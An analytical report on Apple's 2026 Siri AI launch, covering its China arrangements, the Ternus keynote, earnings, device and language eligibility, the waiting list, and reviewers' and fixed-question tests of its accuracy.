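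Reports differ on where the processing happens. In August, TechNode described code in a test version of iOS 27 indicating that requests would stay on the device. They would not go to Apple or to the local company supplying a required "security mechanism", which the phone would download and update automatically. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that cloud requests go through servers in China and bypass Private Cloud Compute. Both could be right if the code describes only Apple's on-device features and the servers handle Qwen. However, MacDailyNews is a fan site and gives no source for its claim.

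According to the same article, phones bought in mainland China, whose model numbers end in CH/A, will stay on the Chinese version even abroad. If so, the owner who moved from Shanghai to Canada will get Apple Intelligence, but with Qwen and the Chinese filter. Apple has given no date for Siri AI in China.

### Apple's sales and its Chinese rivals

Apple's revenue in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, was about $64 billion in its 2025 financial year, or about 15 percent of its total. 金融界 reports that revenue there rose 21 percent year on year in the quarter from July to September 2026. That would bring it to about $17.5 billion, from the $14.5 billion Apple reported for the same quarter of 2025. The research firm IDC put Apple's share of phones shipped in mainland China in 2025 at about 16 percent, almost level with Huawei's.

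Every large Chinese phone maker already has an AI assistant. Huawei has Xiaoyi, Xiaomi has XiaoAI, and Oppo, Vivo and Honor have their own. In October 2024, Honor showed its assistant ordering 2,000 drinks through a delivery app. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE introduced a phone whose assistant read the screen and tapped the buttons in other companies' apps. WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, soon blocked it.

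WeChat could be an even bigger problem for Siri AI in China than WhatsApp is elsewhere. Many Chinese users keep almost all their conversations in it and also use it to pay, book and shop. Unless WeChat's owner, Tencent, cooperated, Siri AI could not use those conversations, and it would find little in Apple's own Messages app. Registration alone would therefore not give Chinese users the assistant Apple demonstrated in June.

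Apple's revenue in Greater China fell 11 percent in the last quarter of 2024. The best evidence that missing AI features hurt sales is Tim Cook's statement to investors that the iPhone 16's year-over-year performance was stronger in markets that had Apple Intelligence. But those markets differed from China in other ways. Huawei had returned to the top of the Chinese market with phones built around its own chips, and Cook attributed about half of the fall in revenue to changes in how much stock resellers held.

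Apple's sales in China have since risen, however. They grew 37 percent in October 2025, a record for that month, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by MacRumors. iPhone shipments in China grew 24.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while the overall market shrank. Apple offered none of its AI features there in either period.

These gains have other explanations. Counterpoint analyst Yang Wang attributed them to people replacing phones they had bought during the pandemic. China was also subsidising phones that cost up to 6,000 yuan, and Apple had priced the standard iPhone 17 at 5,999. Apple sold plenty of iPhones in China without AI, but it might have sold more with it. Losing 5 percent of its sales there would cost Apple about $3 billion a year, but the loss would be almost impossible to detect because sales rise or fall by 20 or 30 percent for other reasons.

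## The September 2026 keynote and the new chief executive

Apple announced Siri AI's release date at its yearly iPhone event in Cupertino, California, on 9 September 2026. The event was John Ternus's first as chief executive, eight days after he took over from Tim Cook. Apple also introduced its first folding iPhone that day.

### How Ternus succeeded Cook

Apple (2026) had announced in April that Cook would become executive chairman on 1 September and that Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, would replace him as chief executive and join the board. The board approved the plan unanimously. Arthur Levinson, its chairman for the previous 15 years, became lead independent director. Cook remained chief executive through the summer, including when Apple announced Siri AI in June.

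Ternus is a mechanical engineer who joined Apple's product design team in 2001 and became a vice president in 2013. He worked on the iPad, the AirPods and many generations of the iPhone and Mac. His job did not include Siri, which Apple had rebuilt under Craig Federighi. Johny Srouji, who had led hardware technologies, took over Ternus's engineering duties as chief hardware officer, according to Constellation Research's *Apple names John Ternus CEO, Cook to Executive Chairman* (2026).

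Cook's new role includes "engaging with policymakers around the world". That would cover the talks with the European Commission, which he had joined in June, and any with Chinese regulators. *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026) reports that he held his 90th and last earnings call on 30 July and announced quarterly revenue of $109.4 billion, up 16 percent. Ternus therefore took over a company that was growing quickly before it released Siri AI.

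### The event and its Siri AI demonstrations

Apple's "Surprise and Shine" event lasted over an hour, according to MacRumors' *Everything Apple Announced at the September 2026 Event* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reported in *Erster Auftritt als Apple-CEO* that Ternus opened it in person at the Steve Jobs Theater and received a standing ovation. Apple then showed a video that began with Cook narrating his own arrival at Apple's headquarters, then explaining that Ternus was the main character.

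In the video, Ternus called the iPhone an "intelligent personal hub". In *John Ternus enters, with folding phones and AI watches*, Jason Snell (2026), who runs the Apple site Six Colors, saw this as a reference to Steve Jobs, who had described the Mac as the centre of a "digital hub" more than 25 years earlier. Snell also interpreted the remark as a criticism of companies that want to replace the smartphone with a new AI device. Ternus argued that a phone is always with its owner and already has the processor, screen, sensors, connection and battery that such a device would need. Snell agreed, but noted that the head of a company that mostly sells phones would make this argument whether or not it was true.

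This is a good argument for keeping a phone, but it doesn't show that people will prefer Siri AI to the other assistants they can install on it.

Apple presented the iPhone, Apple Watch and AirPods updates first and the folding iPhone Duo last. Ternus introduced the Duo with "one more thing", the phrase Jobs used for surprise announcements, according to AppleInsider's *See the crowd go wild for John Ternus* (2026). Snell wrote that Apple spent a lot of time in the presentation on Apple Intelligence, but much of what he described under that heading was hardware, including new chips, watches that listen to conversations, and a camera mode that helps prove a photo is unedited.

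The presentation was a video, so any demonstration of Siri AI in it was recorded. Apple's June 2024 keynote was also recorded, and it showed a version of Siri that Apple took more than two years to deliver. A similar delay was much less likely this time, because the public would have the software in five days and Engadget had already found in early testing that Siri AI could answer complex questions and carry out multi-step requests.

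Apple's written announcement that day mostly repeated the Siri AI abilities it had presented in June. Two Apple Watch features were more surprising. Live Rewind transcribes what someone said in the previous 15 seconds for the wearer to read, and Siri Recap writes a short summary of a conversation, with a title and key points.

Neither was ready in September. Apple planned to release both as betas in late 2026, in English and outside the EU, according to iClarified's *Apple Watch Series 12 Debuts With Health Sensing System and S11 Chip* (2026). Users would also need an iPhone 16 or later, excluding the 16e. Apple was again advertising Siri features alongside hardware that would go on sale before the features were available, but this time it stated the delay and the conditions in advance.

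### The products and their prices

| Product | Starting price in the US |
|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | $1,199 |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | $1,299 |
| iPhone Duo | $1,999 |
| Apple Watch Series 12 | $399 |
| Apple Watch Ultra 4 | $799 |
| AirPods 5 | $129 |

The watch and AirPods prices come from The Next Web's *Apple’s new watches listen, summarise and chime while they do it*. Each of the two Pro phones costs $100 more than its predecessor did at launch a year earlier. The Duo opens to a 7.6-inch screen and costs up to $3,199 with the most storage, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Duo* (2026).

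Siri AI was a free update for phones as old as the iPhone 15 Pro from 2023, so nobody needed to buy any of the new products to get it. It came out four days before the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale. Apple promoted its new phones as better at running AI models.

### What the new chip does for Siri AI

The iPhone 18 Pro and the Duo use a new chip, the A20 Pro. Apple (2026) says it can read 50 percent more data from memory each second than the previous year's A19 Pro. It also has two Neural Engines, the parts of the chip designed for AI calculations, which Apple says double its AI processing power.

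Memory bandwidth matters because a model has to read all its active parameters from memory for every token it writes. If Apple's larger on-device model uses 4 billion parameters, its highest setting, at 2 bits each, it has to read 1 GB per token. A chip that reads 60 GB a second could then write at most 60 tokens a second, and one with 50 percent more bandwidth could write at most 90. The extra Neural Engine should help more with reading a long email or request, because the chip can process many tokens together and its speed is usually limited by how fast it calculates.

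Heat is another limit, because a phone slows its chip when it gets too hot. Apple placed the memory beside the A20 Pro's processor so the processor could touch the cooling system. Apple says this lets the phone run "larger, more complex AI models" for longer.

These changes can't speed up the part of a request that Apple handles on its servers, and they don't seem to give Siri AI any new abilities. Thurrott's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Are Coming on September 18* reports that the A20 Pro can run Apple's latest models on the phone, but Apple had already said in June that the iPhone 17 Pro could run the larger of its two on-device models. Snell guessed that phones still do little AI work themselves. He saw the chip as a bet that app developers will want to avoid the cost and privacy problems of cloud services, and he thought it was the right bet for a company that designs its own chips.

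The main addition Apple promoted for Siri AI on the Duo was a larger screen. Its *iPhone Duo* page recommends the "larger canvas" for conversations with the assistant. This is a minor advantage for a phone that costs $800 more than the iPhone 18 Pro. PPC Land's *Apple's $1,999 iPhone Duo arrives without Siri AI in the EU* (2026) points out that EU buyers can get the Duo but can't use Siri AI on it.

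### The release date and the October languages

Apple set the English release for Monday 14 September and said it would add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October. In a footnote, Apple said it was "working hard to find a path forward" in the EU.

According to another footnote, the daily limits on Apple's server-based features also apply to Siri AI and can vary with the complexity of the request and how busy the system is. Apple said people would be able to pay for expanded access in the future but did not give a price.

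### How analysts and the press reacted

Snell gave one of the more favourable verdicts, calling Siri AI "quite good" and saying Apple Intelligence was finally living up to its promise after a two-year delay. Even so, he expected it only to stop being a serious weakness for Apple.

Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, was more doubtful. He said the test was whether trust in Apple and the enormous number of people who already own its devices would be enough to make customers choose its AI products over "increasingly capable alternatives", as quoted in The National's *Apple's foldable phone launched* (2026). This fits a weakness in Ternus's argument, since people loyal to the iPhone could keep buying it while using another company's assistant.

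Liz Lee of Counterpoint noted that the Duo cost only $100 more than Samsung's competing Galaxy Z Fold. Counterpoint thought Apple could ship up to six million Duos in 2026 and take a quarter of the folding-phone market. Six million Duos at the starting price would bring in about $12 billion, a small part of Apple's yearly revenue. Expert Reviews' *The iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max are here* found the changes to the Pro phones "fairly humdrum" compared with the Duo.

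The audience in the theatre was enthusiastic about Ternus, but AppleInsider's *Sunday Reboot* (2026) called his introduction muted and said the event had gone much as expected.

### Apple's results in November

Apple (2026) reported its next quarterly results on 2 November. Revenue for the three months to 26 September was $114.5 billion, up 12 percent from a year earlier and a record for that quarter. iPhone revenue was $57.6 billion, about half of the total, according to Blake (2026) in *Apple Hits Record $114.5B Revenue in John Ternus' First Report as CEO*. It rose 17.5 percent, according to figures quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*.

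Ternus mentioned "the all-new Siri AI" in his statement as part of the product range for the holiday season. He did not credit it with the quarter's sales, and it could hardly have produced them, because it was available for only 13 of the quarter's 91 days. The iPhone 18 Pro was available for nine.

iPhone revenue had also been growing by about 20 percent a year in each of the last four quarters, as Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, reports, almost entirely with phones that ran the old Siri. Some of the growth came from higher prices, and Apple doesn't publish how many phones it sells. Even so, it is hard to argue that the late assistant had badly damaged iPhone sales overall.

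Apple also couldn't make enough products to meet demand. In October, MacRumors reported that Apple had told some shop employees to warn customers against walking in to buy a Duo. When supply is short, sales figures are a poor measure of how many people wanted the phone, let alone how many wanted it for Siri AI.

On the earnings call, Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, said that Apple would count Siri AI's cloud costs as part of its services business. Apple will also treat part of a device's price as payment for Siri AI and record that revenue gradually over the device's life, as it already does for Maps, the old Siri and iCloud. For example, if Apple assigned $20 of a phone's price to Siri AI and expected the phone to last four years, it would record $5 a year instead of $20 at the sale. This doesn't change what the customer pays, but it makes Apple's reported revenue slightly lower at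 first.

Parekh said both changes would affect gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of products and services. Apple forecast a margin of 45 to 46 percent for the December quarter, down from 47.9 percent, or about 46.9 percent without a one-off benefit from tariff refunds. Memory chip prices are probably the main cause of the expected fall, since Ternus said memory costs were still rising. Snell attributed the fall entirely to them, but Parekh's remark means Siri AI must account for some of it. Apple can't easily save money by putting less memory in its phones, because its larger on-device model needs 12 GB.

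Apple could earn some of the money back if the higher daily limits persuade more people to pay for iCloud+. Snell thought analysts would welcome a plan to make money from AI. But Apple forecast that services revenue would grow only 8 to 9 percent in the December quarter, when analysts had expected 10.7 percent, according to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai. Apple evidently did not expect Siri AI to produce much extra income by then.

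Apple's revenue and profit were slightly above analysts' expectations, but its sales in China were more than $1 billion below them, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*. He reports that the shares were flat after the results came out and fell once Apple gave its forecasts on the call. Investors were therefore probably reacting to the lower margin and slower services growth rather than to Siri AI.

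Bourne, who had been doubtful in September, told the Guardian that Apple's "tepid approach" to AI infrastructure had protected its cash, and that partnerships such as the one with Google's parent company could improve its AI without the financial risks its rivals were taking. Apple's research and development spending still rose by about a third in the 2026 financial year, to $45.8 billion, and Kevan Parekh had linked the growing budget to AI in April.

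## Who could use Siri AI at release and in the weeks after

Users who installed iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 had to turn on the Siri AI beta in Settings and join a waiting list before they could use the assistant. They also needed a recent device with several gigabytes of free storage, had to set it to English, and had to be outside the regions where Apple withheld Siri AI. Most reported waits lasted hours or days, and Apple had dropped the waiting list by 6 November.

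### The conditions on release day

Siri AI runs on the devices that support Apple Intelligence, as Christoffel reported in *Here are the requirements to get Siri AI in iOS 27* (2026). Apple lists them on a support page, along with the storage they need:

| Device | Supported models | Storage needed, up to |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, all iPhone 16 models and later, Air, Duo | 8 GB; 14 GB on the 17 Pro models and later, Air and Duo |
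| iPad | iPad mini with A17 Pro or A20 Pro; any iPad with M1 or later | 8 GB; 14 GB with M4 or later and at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | M1 or later; MacBook Neo | 8 GB; 14 GB with M3 or later and at least 12 GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | All | 8 GB; 14 GB on the M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, each with a supported iPhone | 1.5 GB |

Each device also has to run version 27 of its operating system. Devices that can run Core Advanced, the larger of Apple's two on-device models, need 14 GB of storage instead of 8 GB. Simon measured that model's file at 4.95 GB, so it probably accounts for most of the difference. The 8 GB requirement is about 6 percent of the 128 GB of storage on the cheapest iPhone 15 Pro. Apple warns that an update can temporarily need more space because the device downloads new models before it removes the old ones.

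Siri AI requires the device and Siri to be set to the same supported language, and at release the only one was English. Someone in Tokyo with an iPhone 16 could use Siri AI in September only with both set to English.

Siri AI was unavailable on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU because of the dispute over the Digital Markets Act, and on all devices in mainland China because Apple lacked regulatory clearance. Apple's rule for China makes an exception for a phone bought abroad if its owner's account belongs to another region. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* is therefore too sweeping about China when it warns that changing the phone's settings won't get round the exclusions.

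Apple's usage terms say it may restrict some features by age and vary the restrictions by region, but they don't specify an age. Apple doesn't list a particular type of account as a requirement, apart from the Chinese rule on account regions.

Users who met all these conditions still had to open Settings, choose Siri and tap "Try Siri AI (Beta)". Many may have missed this step, because Apple turned on the other new Apple Intelligence features automatically. Two weeks after release, Cipriani (2026) suggested in *Why isn't Siri AI working in iOS 27?* that people unimpressed by the "new" Siri might still be using the old one.

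### The waiting list

Tapping the button put the user in a queue. Three weeks before release, MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) reported that Apple would show each person an estimated wait and notify them when Siri AI was ready, and that it could change the estimate from its servers according to demand and capacity. Some people who tried the test versions over the summer had waited up to a week.

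Apple does not seem to have published figures on how long users waited for Siri AI after release, so the evidence comes from users' posts. *How To Get Siri AI After Updating To iOS 27* (Sigue, 2026) gave a range of a few minutes to several days. Four days later, *How Long Does The New Siri AI Take To Activate* (deCourville, 2026) cited Reddit users who had waited more than 24 hours, others who had waited up to 48, and someone on Apple's forum who reported a six-day wait.

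deCourville also mentions waits of "several weeks", but iOS 27 had been out for only 12 days when the article appeared. Anyone who had waited that long must have joined during the summer tests. People who got access in ten minutes also had little reason to post about it, so the typical wait was probably shorter than these reports suggest.

Some of the delay may have come from indexing rather than the waiting list. After a major update, an iPhone rebuilds the index it uses to search the owner's data and shows a banner reading "Optimizing Search and Siri" until it finishes. deCourville thinks this may explain the six-day wait. Users had no easy way to check the cause. An Apple representative reportedly told one customer that support staff couldn't see the waiting list.

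The waiting list was still in place at the end of September. On 6 November, Chawake (2026) reported in *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* that Apple had dropped it and that people with eligible iPhones could download the assistant immediately. The list had lasted about seven and a half weeks.

### Usage limits

Apple had also said that Siri AI would have daily limits, but its support pages are inconsistent about whether the limits have started. On its requirements page, Apple describes Siri AI as already "subject to daily usage limits", but on a separate page about the limits, it says it will introduce them "in the future". One page may be out of date, or Apple may have reserved the right to limit Siri AI before it needed to.

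Neither page gives the number of requests allowed. Apple says that someone who reaches a feature's limit will be able to use it again after a "time out period", and under its usage terms, other features on the device will keep working in the meantime. The terms also let Apple slow down or suspend anyone whose use it considers excessive or automated.

Apple plans to raise the limits for subscribers to most iCloud+ plans. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026) took "most" to mean that the cheapest plan, at $0.99 a month, might not qualify. According to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026), Tim Cook told investors in July that there would be "some kind of upgrade possibilities" but gave no details.

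### Why older iPhones don't qualify

iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11 from 2019. Siri AI does not run on the iPhone 11 to 14 or on the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which Apple introduced on the same day as the 15 Pro. TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* attributes the split within the iPhone 15 range to the Pro models' different chip.

Apple gave its fullest explanation in June 2024, when it first set this requirement for Apple Intelligence. John Giannandrea, then its head of AI, told John Gruber in a live podcast recording that the models could in theory run on a very old device, but would be too slow to be useful. He mentioned the device's memory speed and the size of its Neural Engine.

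The device list fits a minimum memory requirement much better than a minimum Neural Engine speed. The iPhone 15 has 6 GB of memory and the 15 Pro has 8 GB, and no supported iPhone, iPad or Mac has less than 8 GB. Apple supports iPads and Macs with the M1, a chip from 2020, but not the iPhone 15, even though it rates the M1's Neural Engine at 11 trillion operations a second and the iPhone 15's at almost 17 trillion.

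On a 6 GB phone, iOS might have to close the user's other apps to make room for even the smaller of Apple's on-device models. Apple hasn't published measurements that show how disruptive this would be.

Memory doesn't fully explain why older phones can't run Siri AI, because the assistant already does some of its work on servers. T3's *While iOS 27 will run on older iPhones* notes that many Apple Intelligence features on the standard iPhone 17 work through Private Cloud Compute. Apple could presumably have built a version for older phones that sent nearly everything to its servers. But Apple would have had to pay to process even simple requests from hundreds of millions more phones, and those phones would have had to send it more personal data.

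### How many iPhones qualified

Apple doesn't publish how many iPhones are in use or how many of each model it sells, so the share that could run Siri AI has to be estimated. The research firm IDC puts iPhone shipments at roughly 230 million in 2024 and just under 250 million in 2025. The percentages in the table below are assumptions that allow for the older and cheaper models Apple kept selling alongside the new ones.

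| Period of sale | iPhones shipped | Assumed share that qualify | Qualifying iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 230 million | 40% (15 Pro and Pro Max) | 92 million |
| September 2024 to September 2026 | 500 million | 85% (mostly iPhone 16 and 17) | 425 million |
| Total | 730 million | | 517 million |

Based on Fortune's figure of roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users, that would be about 34 percent of iPhones. Changing the two assumed shares to 35 and 75 percent would give 30 percent, and changing them to 50 and 95 percent would give 39 percent. All three results are slightly too high because they include phones that people have since lost or broken.

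The regional exclusions lower the figure further. If 30 percent of the qualifying phones were in the EU and mainland China, about 362 million would remain, or 24 percent of all iPhones in use. Many of their owners didn't use their phones in English, so on release day probably fewer than a quarter of iPhone users could have joined the waiting list without changing their phone's language.

### What people without Siri AI still have

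Owners of an iPhone 11 or an iPhone 15 keep the old Siri and get none of the Apple Intelligence features. They do get the rest of iOS 27, including its performance improvements and new Screen Time controls.

People with a supported phone get many other features, even if they can't use Siri AI or haven't turned it on. Apple's new photo-editing tools can extend a picture beyond its edges or change its perspective. Safari can sort open tabs by topic, and the Shortcuts app can build an automation from a written description. The older features, such as notification summaries and live translation, remain. Apple Intelligence supports 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, although not every feature works in all of them.

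These features are available on EU iPhones too. Apple kept its earlier Writing Tools, which can proofread or rewrite a passage, for people without Write with Siri. They can still use the ChatGPT extension where OpenAI offers its service.

It is unclear whether someone who has turned on Siri AI can return to the old Siri, as Apple's requirements page has no instructions for doing so. Setting Siri to a different language from the device might bring the old assistant back, because it would break one of Siri AI's requirements. But Apple warns that a mismatch can make all of Apple Intelligence unavailable, so the user could lose its other features too.

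### The October languages and later updates

Apple had promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October. Christoffel's *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* (2026) reports that developers got them on 16 September, two days after the English release, in the first test version of iOS 27.2. Apple released the finished update on 26 October, and AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) confirms that all five arrived that day.

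National outlets covered the iOS 27.2 update for their own readers. ケータイ Watch's *アップル、日本語対応の「Siri AI」提供開始* (2026) reported on the Japanese version, Erard's *Apple lanza iOS 27.2, que añade soporte para usar Siri AI* (2026) on the Spanish version, and Blake's *iOS 27.2 for iPhone Is Out Now* (2026) on the arrival of French in Canada. After the delays of 2025 and early 2026, Apple had met a published Siri deadline five days early.

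The update did little for iPhone owners in France, Spain or Portugal, who still couldn't use Siri AI on their phones in any language. It mattered most in Japan, South Korea, Latin America and French-speaking Canada. German and Italian may have been left out of the first group partly because most of their speakers live in the EU, whereas French, Spanish and Portuguese have many more speakers elsewhere.

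Siri AI also doesn't support Chinese, so people in Taiwan and Hong Kong can use it only if they set their devices to one of the six supported languages.

Siri AI did not run on the Apple TV at release. MacRumors reported that on 13 October Apple announced a new Apple TV 4K, which has an A19 chip and supports Siri AI. Apple's next iPhone update, iOS 27.3, was still in testing at the start of December.

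Apple still labelled Siri AI a beta on its support page in early November. It does not seem to have removed the label or added a seventh language by early December.

### Why Apple restricted access

Limited server capacity is the best explanation for the waiting list. Apple designed the estimated waits so it could adjust them to demand and capacity, and it says it limits usage because it relies on "powerful server models". A queue let Apple spread out requests in the first few days, when millions of people would try the assistant. The short waits also fit this explanation. If Apple had mainly wanted to check for serious faults before admitting more people, it would probably have made them wait weeks instead of hours or days.

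Apple labelled Siri AI a beta and required people to opt in because it was cautious about errors. It didn't need either step to protect the servers, since the waiting list already did that. People who choose a beta have at least been warned that it may make mistakes. The label also protects Apple, which had just agreed to pay $250 million over features it advertised too early. Caution probably also contributed to the English-only launch, because Apple has to check the assistant's answers and actions separately in each language.

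Outside the EU and China, laws are a much smaller reason for the limits on who can use Siri AI. Apple says its age restrictions may vary by region, which suggests that local rules affect them, but it has not described any rules that delayed the release elsewhere.

The device list only partly supports the suspicion that Apple restricted Siri AI to sell new phones. Apple benefits when an iPhone 15 owner has to upgrade, and the limitation was partly its own doing, because it decided in 2023 to give that phone 6 GB of memory. But if sales had been the main aim, Apple could have reserved Siri AI for the iPhone 17 or 18. Instead it kept the minimum it had set in 2024 and supported Macs that were almost six years old.

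Apple also couldn't easily raise that minimum. It had promised the more personal Siri to buyers of the iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 16, who sued when it didn't arrive. Leaving them out again would have sold some new phones but given them a much stronger complaint.

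## How well it worked: reviews, tests and reported faults

Most reviewers thought Siri AI was far better than the old Siri, especially at finding things in their messages, email and photos. Several also found it slow, and some simple commands took longer than before. It was less reliable when a request needed several steps.

The evidence comes from reviewers' trials, tests with a fixed set of questions, and users' complaints. A trial can show that Siri AI works on a phone full of real data, but the reviewer chooses what to ask and which results to mention. A fixed set of questions allows a fairer comparison between assistants if the set is large enough and resembles what people ask. Complaints reveal faults that a short trial misses, but they are poor evidence of how common a fault is, because people rarely post when a feature works.

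### The summer test versions

Developers could try Siri AI from June 2026 and the public from July. The events of 2024 gave people reason to ask whether Apple's demonstrations were genuine. Nine days after the announcement, Jones (2026), in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, repeated three of them with questions about his own life. Siri AI matched nearly everything Apple had shown, but got one date badly wrong.

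Other early testers had success with personal data. The technology journalist Joanna Stern asked Siri AI what presents to get her children, and its ideas were "pretty dead-on", 9to5Mac reported. When she asked how it knew so much about them, it answered that the information came from the Messages app. A tester described by RedShark News used it to find a TV recommendation that a relative had made weeks earlier and to turn an email on his screen into a calendar event. He thought Siri AI was about six months behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

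Parents could add a list of soccer games or school theme days to their calendar with one request, even from a badly formatted flyer, according to a review excerpted in OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works*.

Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* reported more mixed results in July. Siri AI found passport photos and pictures of the reviewer's nieces. It identified a Muji pen and its nib size through the camera, but failed to recognise a Tiki cup from Ikea. It found delivery updates only in Apple's Mail app, although the reviewer mainly used Gmail. When asked about particular phone settings, it gave up without explaining why or saying where to look. Outside developers weren't responsible for that failure, because Apple makes the Settings app.

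Reviewers' verdicts depended partly on what they wanted from an assistant. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, described himself as a casual user who mostly uses AI in place of a search engine, and he was satisfied after more than a month. Federico Viticci, who runs MacStories, a site about Apple, spent his first weeks trying to use Siri AI in place of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and decided this had been the wrong approach.

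In remarks collected in *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a post on Tsai's blog, Viticci still called it dramatically better at typical Siri tasks, such as setting several timers with one command. He also complained of inconsistent results and error messages that didn't explain what had gone wrong. In his MacStories column, he acknowledged "many" flaws but argued that Apple always starts with ordinary consumers and adds more powerful features later.

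Siri AI's clearest improvement over the old Siri was in following a conversation. A Techlicious writer who compared the two versions for a couple of weeks asked Siri AI to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked which other alarms were set around that time. It listed the ones at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned those on too when asked. The writer considered the new version a clear step up but found a couple of its most advertised features disappointing.

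*The New Siri AI*, another trial from the summer, was more enthusiastic. The reviewer now took trivia questions to Siri AI first because it was easier to open than ChatGPT. But Siri AI failed when a task had no matching app action, because it can't press an app's buttons the way a person would, as ByteDance's assistant in China can.

### Reviews of the released version

Reviews after the 14 September release were also mostly favourable. In *iOS 27 Review*, Moren (2026) describes a long drive on which he asked for an old episode of *The Rest Is History*, a podcast he didn't subscribe to, about the American Revolution. Siri AI found one after a pause and played it when he said "Play that". He wouldn't have tried this with the old Siri, and he couldn't safely have searched for the episode by hand.

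Siri AI also told Moren when a pool party was and who would be there, based on a text from his wife. It identified one guest with an ambiguous name because the name appeared next to their partner's. It added a flight from a web page to his calendar and helped him identify a set of IKEA curtain rods. But when he asked how far away a skyscraper was, it measured the distance along a route. Moren warned that Siri AI could still misunderstand requests and invent facts, as other assistants built on language models do.

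David Pogue, a technology journalist who had used the test versions all summer, put 125 requests to the released version, ranging from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" He called it "a life changer". Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that it worked well but mentioned "a few failures", which he took as a sign that it needed to connect to more apps, including Apple's Health app. If "a few" means five to ten, Siri AI succeeded on 92 to 96 percent of the requests, but Pogue wrote them himself and was already an admirer.

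Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, found Pogue's list helpful because he had learned to use the old Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages while driving, and he needed examples of what else to ask. Snell and Moren also thought old habits would keep people from using the new abilities.

Pogue then published a log of one busy day, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026). It is more useful for judging reliability because it includes requests he made when he needed the answer. The log lists 14 requests made between Wednesday evening and 8 pm on Thursday, of which 12 worked. Siri AI gave him his flight time while he was packing and his hotel loyalty number with a queue behind him. It used his photos to find the name of a barbecue restaurant from an earlier visit to Austin, and sent his wife a picture when he said "Send this to Nicki".

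Pogue reported two failures. Siri AI told him it could find no photo of him with Tim Cook, though he had one. He admitted that he had never labelled Cook's face in the Photos app, and Siri AI found the picture when he asked for photos of himself at Apple's headquarters. Later, when he asked for the closest food of any kind, it directed him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

Siri AI succeeded at 12 of Pogue's 14 requests, or 86 percent. With so small a sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 98 percent, even if he had chosen the requests at random. They weren't random, because he picked a hectic day to show what Siri AI could do.

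### Tests with a fixed set of questions

Stuff, a British technology magazine, put the same ten questions to Siri AI and its rivals. In June Grabham (2026), in *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini the same 10*, compared it with Gemini, and in July he did the same with ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT to suggest questions and then altered them. Seven of the ten can be checked at least in part. Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* gives these answers:

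| Question | Siri AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fare from Times Square to Coney Island | $2.90 | $2.90 |
| 17 sheep, all but 9 die | 9 left | 9 left |
| Price of a ball that costs $1 less than a bat, $1.10 together | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Tomorrow's weather for a flight from London to Sydney | Sydney only: drizzle possible, up to 19°C | London: 30°C; Sydney: sunny, about 15°C |
| Winner of the 2034 World Cup | Not played yet | Not played yet |
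| Time for 100 machines to make 100 widgets | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| When two trains meet | 11:13:20 | 11:12, corrected to 11:13:20 |

The other three questions asked for a poem, an opinion on lying and an example of something the assistant didn't know. Grabham gave no scores. He found that most of the answers were very similar and that Siri AI's were generally shorter, which he thought suited a phone. He preferred ChatGPT's poem but thought Siri AI solved the train problem more cleanly.

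The verdict doesn't account for both assistants giving an old price for the New York subway. The fare had gone up to $3 in January 2026, and Gemini had given the right price in June. This was probably the most practical question in the set for someone planning a journey, and an assistant with web access should have got it right. The two forecasts for Sydney also differ, and Grabham didn't say which was closer.

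The riddles are weak evidence of reasoning because the bat and widget problems come from a famous psychology test, and both will have appeared many times in a language model's training data. None of the questions required Siri AI to find something in the user's own data or do anything in an app, so the results can't show whether it is good at the work Apple mainly built it for.

Earlier tests of the old Siri used many more questions. In 2018 the investment firm Loup Ventures asked four assistants 800 questions each. Siri answered 78.5 percent correctly and Google Assistant 85.5 percent, according to MacRumors' *Siri on iOS Answered 78.5% of Queries Correctly in Latest Test* (2018). That difference of 56 questions is too large to attribute to luck, whereas in a ten-question test a single mistake changes the score by ten percentage points.

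MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025) reported on a narrower test from January 2025, in which Siri named fewer than half of the Super Bowl winners correctly and credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 victories they never had. Gruber asked a different sports question four times and got four different wrong answers. Repeating a question is an easy way to check whether an assistant is reliable or was right by chance, but most of the published trials of Siri AI describe a single attempt.

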